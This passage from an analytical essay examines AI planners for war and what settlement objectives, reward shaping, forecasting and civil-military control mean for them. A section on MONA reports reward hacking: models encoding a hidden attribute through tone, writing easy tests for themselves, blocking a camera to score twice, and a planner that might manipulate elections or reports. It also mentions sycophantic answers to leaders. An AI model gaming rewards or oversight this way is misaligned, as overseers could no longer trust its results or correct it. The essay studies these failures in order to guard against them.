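Peace research offers some candidates for a war index. According to BISA's *How to prevent civil war recurrence* (2026), a conference summary of the research behind the Birmingham report, renewed conflict is 11 percent less likely after peace agreements with measures to include women, and 37 percent less likely if the United Nations also leads the process. A staff can observe both features on the day of signing. However, the differences may partly reflect which wars attract UN leadership, the same difficulty that divides Fortna from her critics. A planner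 that added a clause on women to every draft treaty to reduce the risk of renewed conflict would be assuming a causal effect that the figures may not show.

### Rewards along the way

Distant aims also make it harder to train a planner by reinforcement learning. If the program is rewarded for a settlement only at the end of a long simulated war, it gets almost no guidance on which early decisions helped. Designers therefore add smaller rewards during the simulation, a practice called reward shaping.

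Careless reward shaping changes what the program learns to do. Giving it points for each day that police patrol a captured town could teach it to prolong the war, as could points for each day of strikes. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards written by language models, warns that repeated bonuses can favor delay. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it may still change which plan scores highest.

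Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of shaping does not change which policy is optimal. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, for how promising it looks. For each move from s to a new situation s′, the program gets an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. The program therefore gains reward for moving to a more promising situation and loses it for moving back.

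Without discounting (γ = 1), the extra rewards add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. Suppose the potential is 200 times the current chance of a settlement. If that chance goes from 0.5 to 0.3 and then to 0.6, the extra rewards are −40 and +60. They add up to 20, which is the final potential of 120 minus the initial 100. The path in between doesn't affect the total, so the program cannot gain extra reward by repeatedly lowering and restoring the chance of a settlement.

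The best plan stays the same only if the final potential also makes no difference. In a process without an end, discounting shrinks its effect to zero. For processes that do end, such as a war simulation, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard remedy of setting the potential to zero in every final situation. Shaping then adds the same total to every plan's score. In the example that total is −100, so Plan A scores −220 and Plan B scores −280, and Plan A still leads by 60.

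Correct shaping therefore cannot add a settlement to an objective that lacks one. It only helps a program find the best plan for its existing objective faster. If the designer leaves the final potential in place, Plan A ends with a potential of 40 and Plan B with 120, and Plan B wins by 20 points. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that with a limited horizon, this leftover potential changes what the program optimizes. Here it is equivalent to a terminal value of 200 points. A team that wants a terminal value should say so, because a reviewer who reads "shaping" may assume that it has no effect on the choice of plan.

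### What forecasters can and cannot predict

Every method that compares Plans A and B needs a forecast of the chance of a settlement. The table shows which plan ranks first if the true chances are 0.2 and 0.6 but the forecast is wrong.

| Forecast for A and B | Settlement worth 200 points | Chance of at least 0.5 | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.6 (correct) | B | B | B |
| 0.55 and 0.6 (A too high) | A | A | B |
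| 0.2 and 0.3 (B too low) | A | neither | B |

The strict ranking seems robust only because both bad forecasts still put the plans in the right order. It would also choose Plan B for an advantage of 0.001. With a terminal value, the size of the advantage matters. If the staff believes it is only 0.1, Plan B wins only if a settlement is worth more than 600 points.

Models predict where violence will continue fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting change. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* used two decades of detailed data from Colombia and Indonesia to predict violence a year ahead. Its models reliably identified persistent hot spots but predicted new outbreaks poorly. Blair and Sambanis (2020) were more optimistic. In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, they reported that a simple model based on theories of escalation predicted the start of civil wars over short periods with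 high accuracy.

In an earlier round of the VIEWS contest, according to Hegre and colleagues, most models did worse than a forecast of no change. In the data, 87 percent of monthly country death counts are zero, so a model that always predicts no deaths is usually right but never predicts violence. Hegre and colleagues now ask teams for a range of outcomes with probabilities. A planner needs the same, since a 1 percent chance of 12,000 deaths and a certainty of 120 have the same average but call for different preparations.

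Forecasts of a war's severity can span a very wide range. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) simulated hypothetical civil wars in four countries. For China and India the most likely toll was around 50,000 battle deaths, but the forecasts for all four countries were broadly uncertain. Forecasts also become less accurate at longer horizons. The forecasts of escalation and de-escalation in *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) were still useful three months ahead, though weaker and less stable, but a settlement in month 36 is far beyond that horizon.

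AI forecasters have improved very quickly on ordinary questions. In contests on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of the ten best bots trailed ten professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, which Wilson (2026) treats as a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on the institute's own benchmark, which includes questions built from conflict data. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. The institute last collected their predictions in 2024, so its comparison depends on a statistical adjustment.

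These results do not apply directly to war plans. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out in spring 2026 that the questions with known answers were mostly short-term. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the point is easy to check. Tests on conflict are also short-term. For example, the task in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) is to predict whether deaths will rise by more than 30 percent over the next 14 days.

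General-purpose models can also fail badly on wars that are thinly covered in their training data. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, could predict whether fighting would escalate in 22 countries. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage for their level of violence. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in 120 cases from the four most heavily covered countries, though five occurred. A simple statistical model did better overall using eleven numbers about recent violence and no country names. Giving the language models recent data made most of their forecasts worse. The best current systems are far stronger, but a command should run the same check on its own software before trusting it on an obscure theater.

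The harder problem is that a planner needs to know what will happen if the attacker does one thing rather than another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when researchers tested AI systems on such "if" questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement but still rated the systems below top human forecasters.

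Even a correct answer to an "if" question can mislead a planner. Armies may spare the police mainly in wars that are already mild. A forecaster could then correctly say that peace is more likely if the army spares the police, even though sparing them does not cause the peace. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide from a forecasting company, directs customers who can choose whether the condition happens to a separate tool that forecasts the result of each option. Alexander knows of no studies of how well this type of forecast works. He describes an attempt to study the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position after changing one decision. Planners could run the same experiment in a military simulator, but the answer's accuracy would depend on how well the simulator models the peace.

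There seems to be no comparable test of how well AI can predict the length of wars. Individual forecasts exist, but one forecast about one war is little evidence of accuracy, whether or not it proves right. In July 2026, for example, forecasters on Metaculus gave about a 15 percent chance of a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine that year and put the most likely date in November 2027, according to ForUA's *Шанси на швидкий мир низькі* (2026).

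### A false number or an honest blank

With forecasts this weak, a staff might prefer to leave the political term blank and admit that it doesn't know. A made-up value such as 0.55 looks like knowledge, so it can help an official win approval for a bad plan, and officers who would have asked about the police may stop asking once they see a figure on the screen.

A term left blank in the planning formula counts as zero, so the software picks Plan A without any sign that something is missing. Someone reading a written report can notice a blank and think about what belongs there. To give planners the same chance, the software would have to withhold its ranking of the plans until a person had dealt with the blank.

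The staff can often avoid estimating the gap between the two chances precisely by working out how large it must be for Plan B to score higher. The gap must exceed 60 divided by the value of a settlement, which is 0.3 if a settlement is worth 200 points and 0.06 if it is worth 1,000. If experts' estimates of the gap range from 0.1 to 0.5, Plan B scores higher across the whole range at 1,000 points, so their disagreement doesn't affect the choice. At 200 points, the choice depends on which estimate is right, and the staff should tell the commander so instead of averaging the guesses.

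The objection is much stronger when software searches thousands of plans. A rough forecast can separate two very different plans, but a large search will find the plans for which the forecast is most wrong, like the 23 that passed by luck. The objection also holds when the errors are biased in one direction, as they would be if the people supplying the figures wanted a quick war. In either case, it would be safer to use the software to find fuel shortages and timetable conflicts in a handful of plans, and to have people who know the country compare what each plan would leave behind.

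## Who should decide what the settlement is worth?

Software can calculate that Plan B beats Plan A if a settlement is worth more than 150 points, but someone has to tell it what the settlement is worth. In that example a point equals one casualty, so whoever sets the value decides how many soldiers a government will risk for a better chance of peace. Voters can remove a leader who decides badly, but they can't remove an engineer at a software company and will probably never hear of the staff officer who entered the value.

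### Settings that nobody chose

Suppose the president would value a settlement at 400 points, but nobody asks him. If the vendor ships the planner with the value set to zero, the planner picks Plan A. If an officer notices the setting and enters 100, which looks high next to a penalty of one point a day, Plan A still wins by 20 points. At the president's 400, Plan B would have won by 100. The government is about to fight a different war from the one the president would have chosen, even though nobody has disobeyed an order.

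The planning horizon and the constraints are political choices too. A vendor may set a 90-day horizon because longer simulations run slowly, but the customer's planner then does not account for anything that happens after the third month. Whoever puts waterworks but not police stations on the list of banned targets is deciding which parts of the enemy's state should survive.

Software has to start with some setting, so defaults are hard to avoid. Designers can at least make the planner show each default beside its recommendation, with the name of the person who approved it and the value at which the recommendation would change.

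### Huntington's division of labor

The classic argument for keeping soldiers and politicians apart is Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under what he called objective control, civilians decide when and why to use force, and officers plan and run the operations with little interference. Classics of Strategy's summary of the book describes this as a bargain in which officers get autonomy in their own field and in return serve any civilian group that legitimately holds power. US military education still relies heavily on the theory, according to NDU Press (2025), the National Defense University's publisher.

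Under Huntington's theory, the value of a settlement is a matter of policy, so neither an officer nor a vendor should set it. But the order of work he recommends creates a problem. In *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), Brooks quotes his advice that an officer facing a partly political decision "should formulate his military solution first and then alter it" after hearing from political advisers. A program built this way would search for the best combat plan and send the advisers only that one, Plan A. For example, they might raise its chance of producing a settlement from 0.2 to 0.3 by banning strikes on police stations, but they would never learn that the search had discarded Plan B, which had a chance of 0.6.

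The division also assumes that politicians can state their aims before they see any plans. Brooks quotes General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said in 2015 that officers learn to start from a clear objective and build a campaign toward it. Elected officials, he said, first ask what options they have and then work out their objectives from those. He said the likelihood of an elected official beginning with a well-defined objective was "almost zero".

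A planner that requires a value for the settlement as its first input will often get a guess. It could instead show leaders the threshold of 150 casualties. Leaders who cannot name a figure may still know whether the settlement is worth more or less than that to them.

### Questioning the plan in detail

Eliot Cohen, a military historian and former Pentagon official, rejected Huntington's separation in *Supreme Command* (2002). He studied Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, who all constantly questioned their generals. Cohen called this an unequal dialogue. In the Hoover Institution's summary, both sides openly debate proposals and assumptions, and the political leader has the last word.

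In a PBS NewsHour interview, Cohen described Churchill's reaction to a January 1941 exercise in which a German invasion of Britain went very well for the Germans. Churchill wanted to know how many ships and aircraft the planners had given the enemy, what losses they had assumed and where the invaders got their fuel. The war cabinet was about to decide whether to send tanks to North Africa or keep them at home, so a pessimistic assumption in the exercise could have changed the war.

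AI planners could make this kind of questioning much easier. A leader could ask how the ranking changes if only 40 percent of the police stay at work, and get an answer in minutes. But the answer would cover only what the model includes, and a language model may produce the answer the leader wants to hear. The Claremont Review of Books notes that Cohen's four leaders tolerated and promoted men who disagreed with them. The nearest equivalent for software may be a second team with a different model, whose job is to show where the two models' results differ.

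Leaders need to see disagreements among their commanders because some of them are about priorities. The Royal Air Force's bomber commanders wanted to drop material that would confuse German radar. Its air-defense commanders objected that the Germans would copy the technique and use it over British cities. Cohen says there was no right answer, so Churchill had to choose. A program that averaged the two recommendations would have hidden the choice from him.

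Few leaders are like Churchill, but Cohen thought an average leader could follow Lincoln's example. Lincoln had almost no military experience, and he asked basic questions about what the army was trying to do and how.

### When the civilians want the small force

The planning for Iraq is the hard case for Cohen's argument because civilians did question the generals. Rumsfeld used his own approach, which RAAF Runway, an Australian air force website, describes as special operations, air power and a limited, fast armored attack. Before the invasion, The Globalist reported that Rumsfeld, Wolfowitz and Feith had apparently used Cohen's book to discredit officers who opposed unusually bold plans. Civilian leaders themselves pressed for the small force and the hopeful assumptions, so civilian control alone does not prevent neglect of the aftermath.

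Cohen's defenders can fairly reply that Rumsfeld followed only half of the method, because he asked hard questions but did not welcome the answers. But the method gives little protection against leaders who don't want bad news, because it relies on them to welcome it.

Officers have also defended work that a settlement may need. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the defense secretary asked top commanders about cutting a program to protect civilians during operations, then cut it against their advice.

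In the planning formula, the remedy is to separate the job of valuing a settlement from the job of forecasting its chances. Otherwise, an official who wants the fast plan can hide that he cares little about the peace by announcing a value of 1,000 and forecasting that Plan B raises the chance of a settlement by only 0.05. Plan B then gains 50 points, 10 fewer than it needs, and Plan A wins.

Elected leaders should set the settlement's value, and people who have no stake in whether the war goes ahead should supply the forecast. These forecasters are unlikely to be completely independent, since intelligence analysts and diplomats work for the same president. But officials will find it harder to slip in a convenient figure if the software records who supplied each forecast and shows the results of comparable interventions beside it.

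### A machine with long-range political aims

Even a well-chosen political aim can cause problems when a powerful planner pursues it. A program rewarded for a country's stability in five years can increase its reward by influencing anything that affects the result, including elections, news coverage and the reports that officials use to judge stability. The risk is small if the software only ranks plans for people to read, but it grows if AI agents run parts of a campaign for months and learn from the results.

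Some alignment research therefore favors training systems to look only a short way ahead and leaving long-term judgments to people. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, developed at Google DeepMind and called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score through a series of actions its designers would not want.

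In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program chooses each action for the reward it brings now plus all the rewards it expects later. A program trained with MONA chooses the action with the highest r<sup>I</sup> + r<sup>A</sup>, where r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future, made without seeing what the action leads to. Later events never change the score for an earlier action, so the program gains nothing by preparing a trick for later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it has no incentive to control future states or rewards, though it can still gain by misleading the overseer now.

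They tested the method in three settings. In one, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass the nationality on through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, but with MONA it did not. In another setting, a model wrote its own tests before writing code. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests, while MONA produced lower measured scores but better code.

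The third setting was a simple grid in which a program was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the program could block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that ordinary training led to this trick 91.5 percent of the time and MONA training never did.

A military version of blocking the camera would be to close the offices that report violence from the provinces, then count provinces with no reports as stable. People can lose track of a war in a similar way without meaning to. Brooks recounts that in April 2019 the US command in Afghanistan stopped regularly assessing how much of the population the Taliban controlled in each district. The military gave various reasons for withholding or dropping such measures, including that they were not useful.

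### What people would have to supply

Suppose a planner trained with MONA chooses operations one week at a time. Destroying the telephone exchange that links the enemy's capital to its provincial commanders would prevent 8 casualties this week, but experts on the country estimate that it would lower the chance of a settlement by 0.1. If the leaders value a settlement at 200 points and each casualty prevented at 1 point, the approval term is −20, the total is −12, and the planner leaves the exchange alone. People supply all the judgments about the aftermath, and the planner is never rewarded for what the country looks like years later.

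Under MONA, the plan therefore depends heavily on the experts' judgment. If they neglect the aftermath, as the officials planning for Iraq did, they will enter zero for the telephone exchange, and the planner will reproduce their neglect by destroying the exchange to gain 8 points.

The experts also have to predict results themselves. When Farquhar and colleagues had a second, fixed model finish the loan task and based approval on how its decision scored, the cheating returned. Staffs learn to wargame courses of action, but a staff that approved each operation by its score in a campaign simulator would lose much of the protection. Overseers could consult a prediction market instead, but traders might correctly predict a high score without mentioning that it depends on a trick.

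Reviewing the targets individually looks manageable. Half an hour on each of 340 targets a day comes to 170 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The experts would also have to judge the week's list as a whole, because destroying any one of ten bridges may do little harm while destroying all ten cuts off the capital's food.

Replacing human overseers with another program does not yet work well. In Heath's pilot, the best learned overseer allowed no cheating, but the program being overseen did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under ideal approval. Heath attributes the low rate to insufficient training, and his runs were very short.

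MONA also has a drawback even with good overseers, because a program will not learn an excellent plan if nobody can see why it is good. In January 2025 the DeepMind researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of that time, which they thought people could still monitor and correct. Systems have become much more capable since then, but nobody appears to have tested MONA on a campaign planner.

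### Procedures before the first strike

Some safeguards need no new technology. In *War Without a Theory of Victory* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Funderburke, the former White House official who criticized the June memorandum with Iran, lists five questions for leaders to answer before a war. He wrote them about Iran, but an AI planner could use the answers in any war.

| Question for political leaders | Use in a planner |
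|---|---|
| What political end state do we want? | Defines the settlement that the leaders have to value |
| What would the enemy's government, nuclear posture or regional role look like afterwards? | Gives conditions to check at the planning horizon |
| How will military action produce that outcome? | Lets experts estimate how each operation changes the chance of it |
| Which red lines and off-ramps will keep escalation from defeating our aims? | Supplies constraints and points at which to stop |
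| Which diplomatic, economic and information measures will we use, and in what order? | Shows which people and money to reserve |

Franks's briefing of December 2001 would have passed the first two questions and failed the third. The list also needs a sixth question, about what the enemy would accept and who could sign on its behalf.

Written answers can be as vague as spoken ones, so a reviewer should check that each one changes something in the plan. Leaders may also resist answering the questions at all. When critics said that the White House had bypassed its advisory process over Iran, the press secretary replied that the president did not need "layers and layers of bureaucrats" to make decisions. Answering six questions in writing requires few staff, but it creates a record that opponents could use later. Keeping the answers classified during the war would reduce leaders' fear of that.

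A required termination annex would go further by making the staff write down how the war ends and who enforces the terms. On its own, it could fail as the annex in the imagined campaign did, because that annex was written in week four, after the first strikes had already undermined it. The annex should therefore list what the combat plan must leave working. Software can compare that list with the target list every day and send any conflict between the two to a named official.

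*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a civilian stop rule that would apply once a war is under way. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies that halt new releases when a service fails too often. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the AI system involved from comparable missions, start an independent review and require a public explanation. A defense bill from the House Armed Services Committee would extend Pentagon AI policy to systems that materially influence operational planning, but Hudson points out that it includes no automatic pause.

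An enemy could try to trigger such a rule by placing civilians near targets, and a pause during a battle could lead to deaths. But the rule would suspend only the software, so commanders could continue by slower means.

Hudson's trigger is civilian harm, so a campaign could ruin every prospect of a settlement without setting it off. A second trigger could cover the conditions a plan depends on. If the plan assumes that half the police will be at work on day 10 and they are not, leaders would have to confirm in writing that they still want to continue as planned. Such a rule would have made Rumsfeld and Franks justify stopping reinforcements in April 2003, while looters emptied Baghdad's ministries.

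Diplomats on the planning team could tell the staff whom a strike might alienate. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes a similar role that already exists in British targeting doctrine, the policy adviser, who considers whether a strike should go ahead. A legal adviser considers whether it would be lawful, but a lawful strike can still anger a country whose support the settlement needs. Summers wants allied governments to agree on which of these judgments should stay with people before AI targeting is fully in place.

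Diplomats are not necessarily good planners, however. Mongan, in *The End of CSO*, calls operational planning a core weakness of the State Department, where he worked on conflicts for two decades. In one African country, security planners decided that a new mission needed 50 people to protect it. That left room for just four to do its work, and nobody went back to ask what those four could achieve.

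### Who is left to do the work

In 2025 and 2026 the United States closed or shrank several of the bodies that could have supplied this expertise. The State Department disbanded its Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, whose predecessor the Bush administration had created in 2004 after the failures in Iraq and Afghanistan. The bureau monitored peace agreements and analyzed conflicts worldwide, according to Lewis and Pamuk. The Foreign Service Journal's *State Department Unveils Reorganization Plan* (2025) reports that the move was part of a reorganization affecting about 300 bureaus and offices. Mongan writes that the bureau's legal role as coordinator appeared to pass to the department's refugee bureau.

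On 1 July 2025 the State Department also took over the work of the US Agency for International Development. The agency's inspector general noted staffing constraints and little time for planning (USAID OIG, 2025). The department was also short of regional expertise. During the Iran war, PBS NewsHour reported, its Middle East bureau was led for a time by someone with limited management experience. A diplomat who had joined the department in 1984 previously held the post. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut governance and stabilization programs further, according to The Washington Institute (2026).

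The administration also took control of the US Institute of Peace, which Congress had founded to work on preventing and ending conflicts. *Trump added his name to the U.S. Institute of Peace building* (Price and Fields, 2025) reports that the administration had renamed the institute after President Trump by December 2025. A federal judge had ruled the takeover unlawful in May, but an appeals court suspended her ruling and then paused the case, the institute's ousted acting president writes in Just Security. The appeals court was waiting for a Supreme Court decision on a related case. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports that this decision gave presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. It probably weakens the institute's position.

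The military's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. It also scrapped its database of civilian harm and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments, according to The Intercept (2026). A planner could have learned from that kind of record. By August 2026, Defense One described a partial restoration of the wider program as possible.

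The Army kept its peacekeeping institute but renamed it the Security Force Assistance and Stability Integration Directorate (SFASID). Bortz (2025), in *New Name, Expanded Mission for Peacekeeping and Stability Operations Institute*, explains that it still works on peacekeeping but now does more to support the units that train foreign forces. The headquarters of those units closed in January 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Security Force Assistance Command Headquarters Inactivates at Fort Bragg* (2026). SFASID still lists governance and the rule of law among its specialties, so the government has not lost this expertise entirely.

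Mongan proposes a planning cell of 20 to 25 people at the State Department to combine policy, security and conflict planning. He spent much of his career in the bureau that closed, so he is hardly neutral, but the proposal is modest. The cell would be less than half the size of Task Force IV, and it would exist before anyone ordered a war plan. It would also need early access to that plan, which Jay Garner's reconstruction office did not have.
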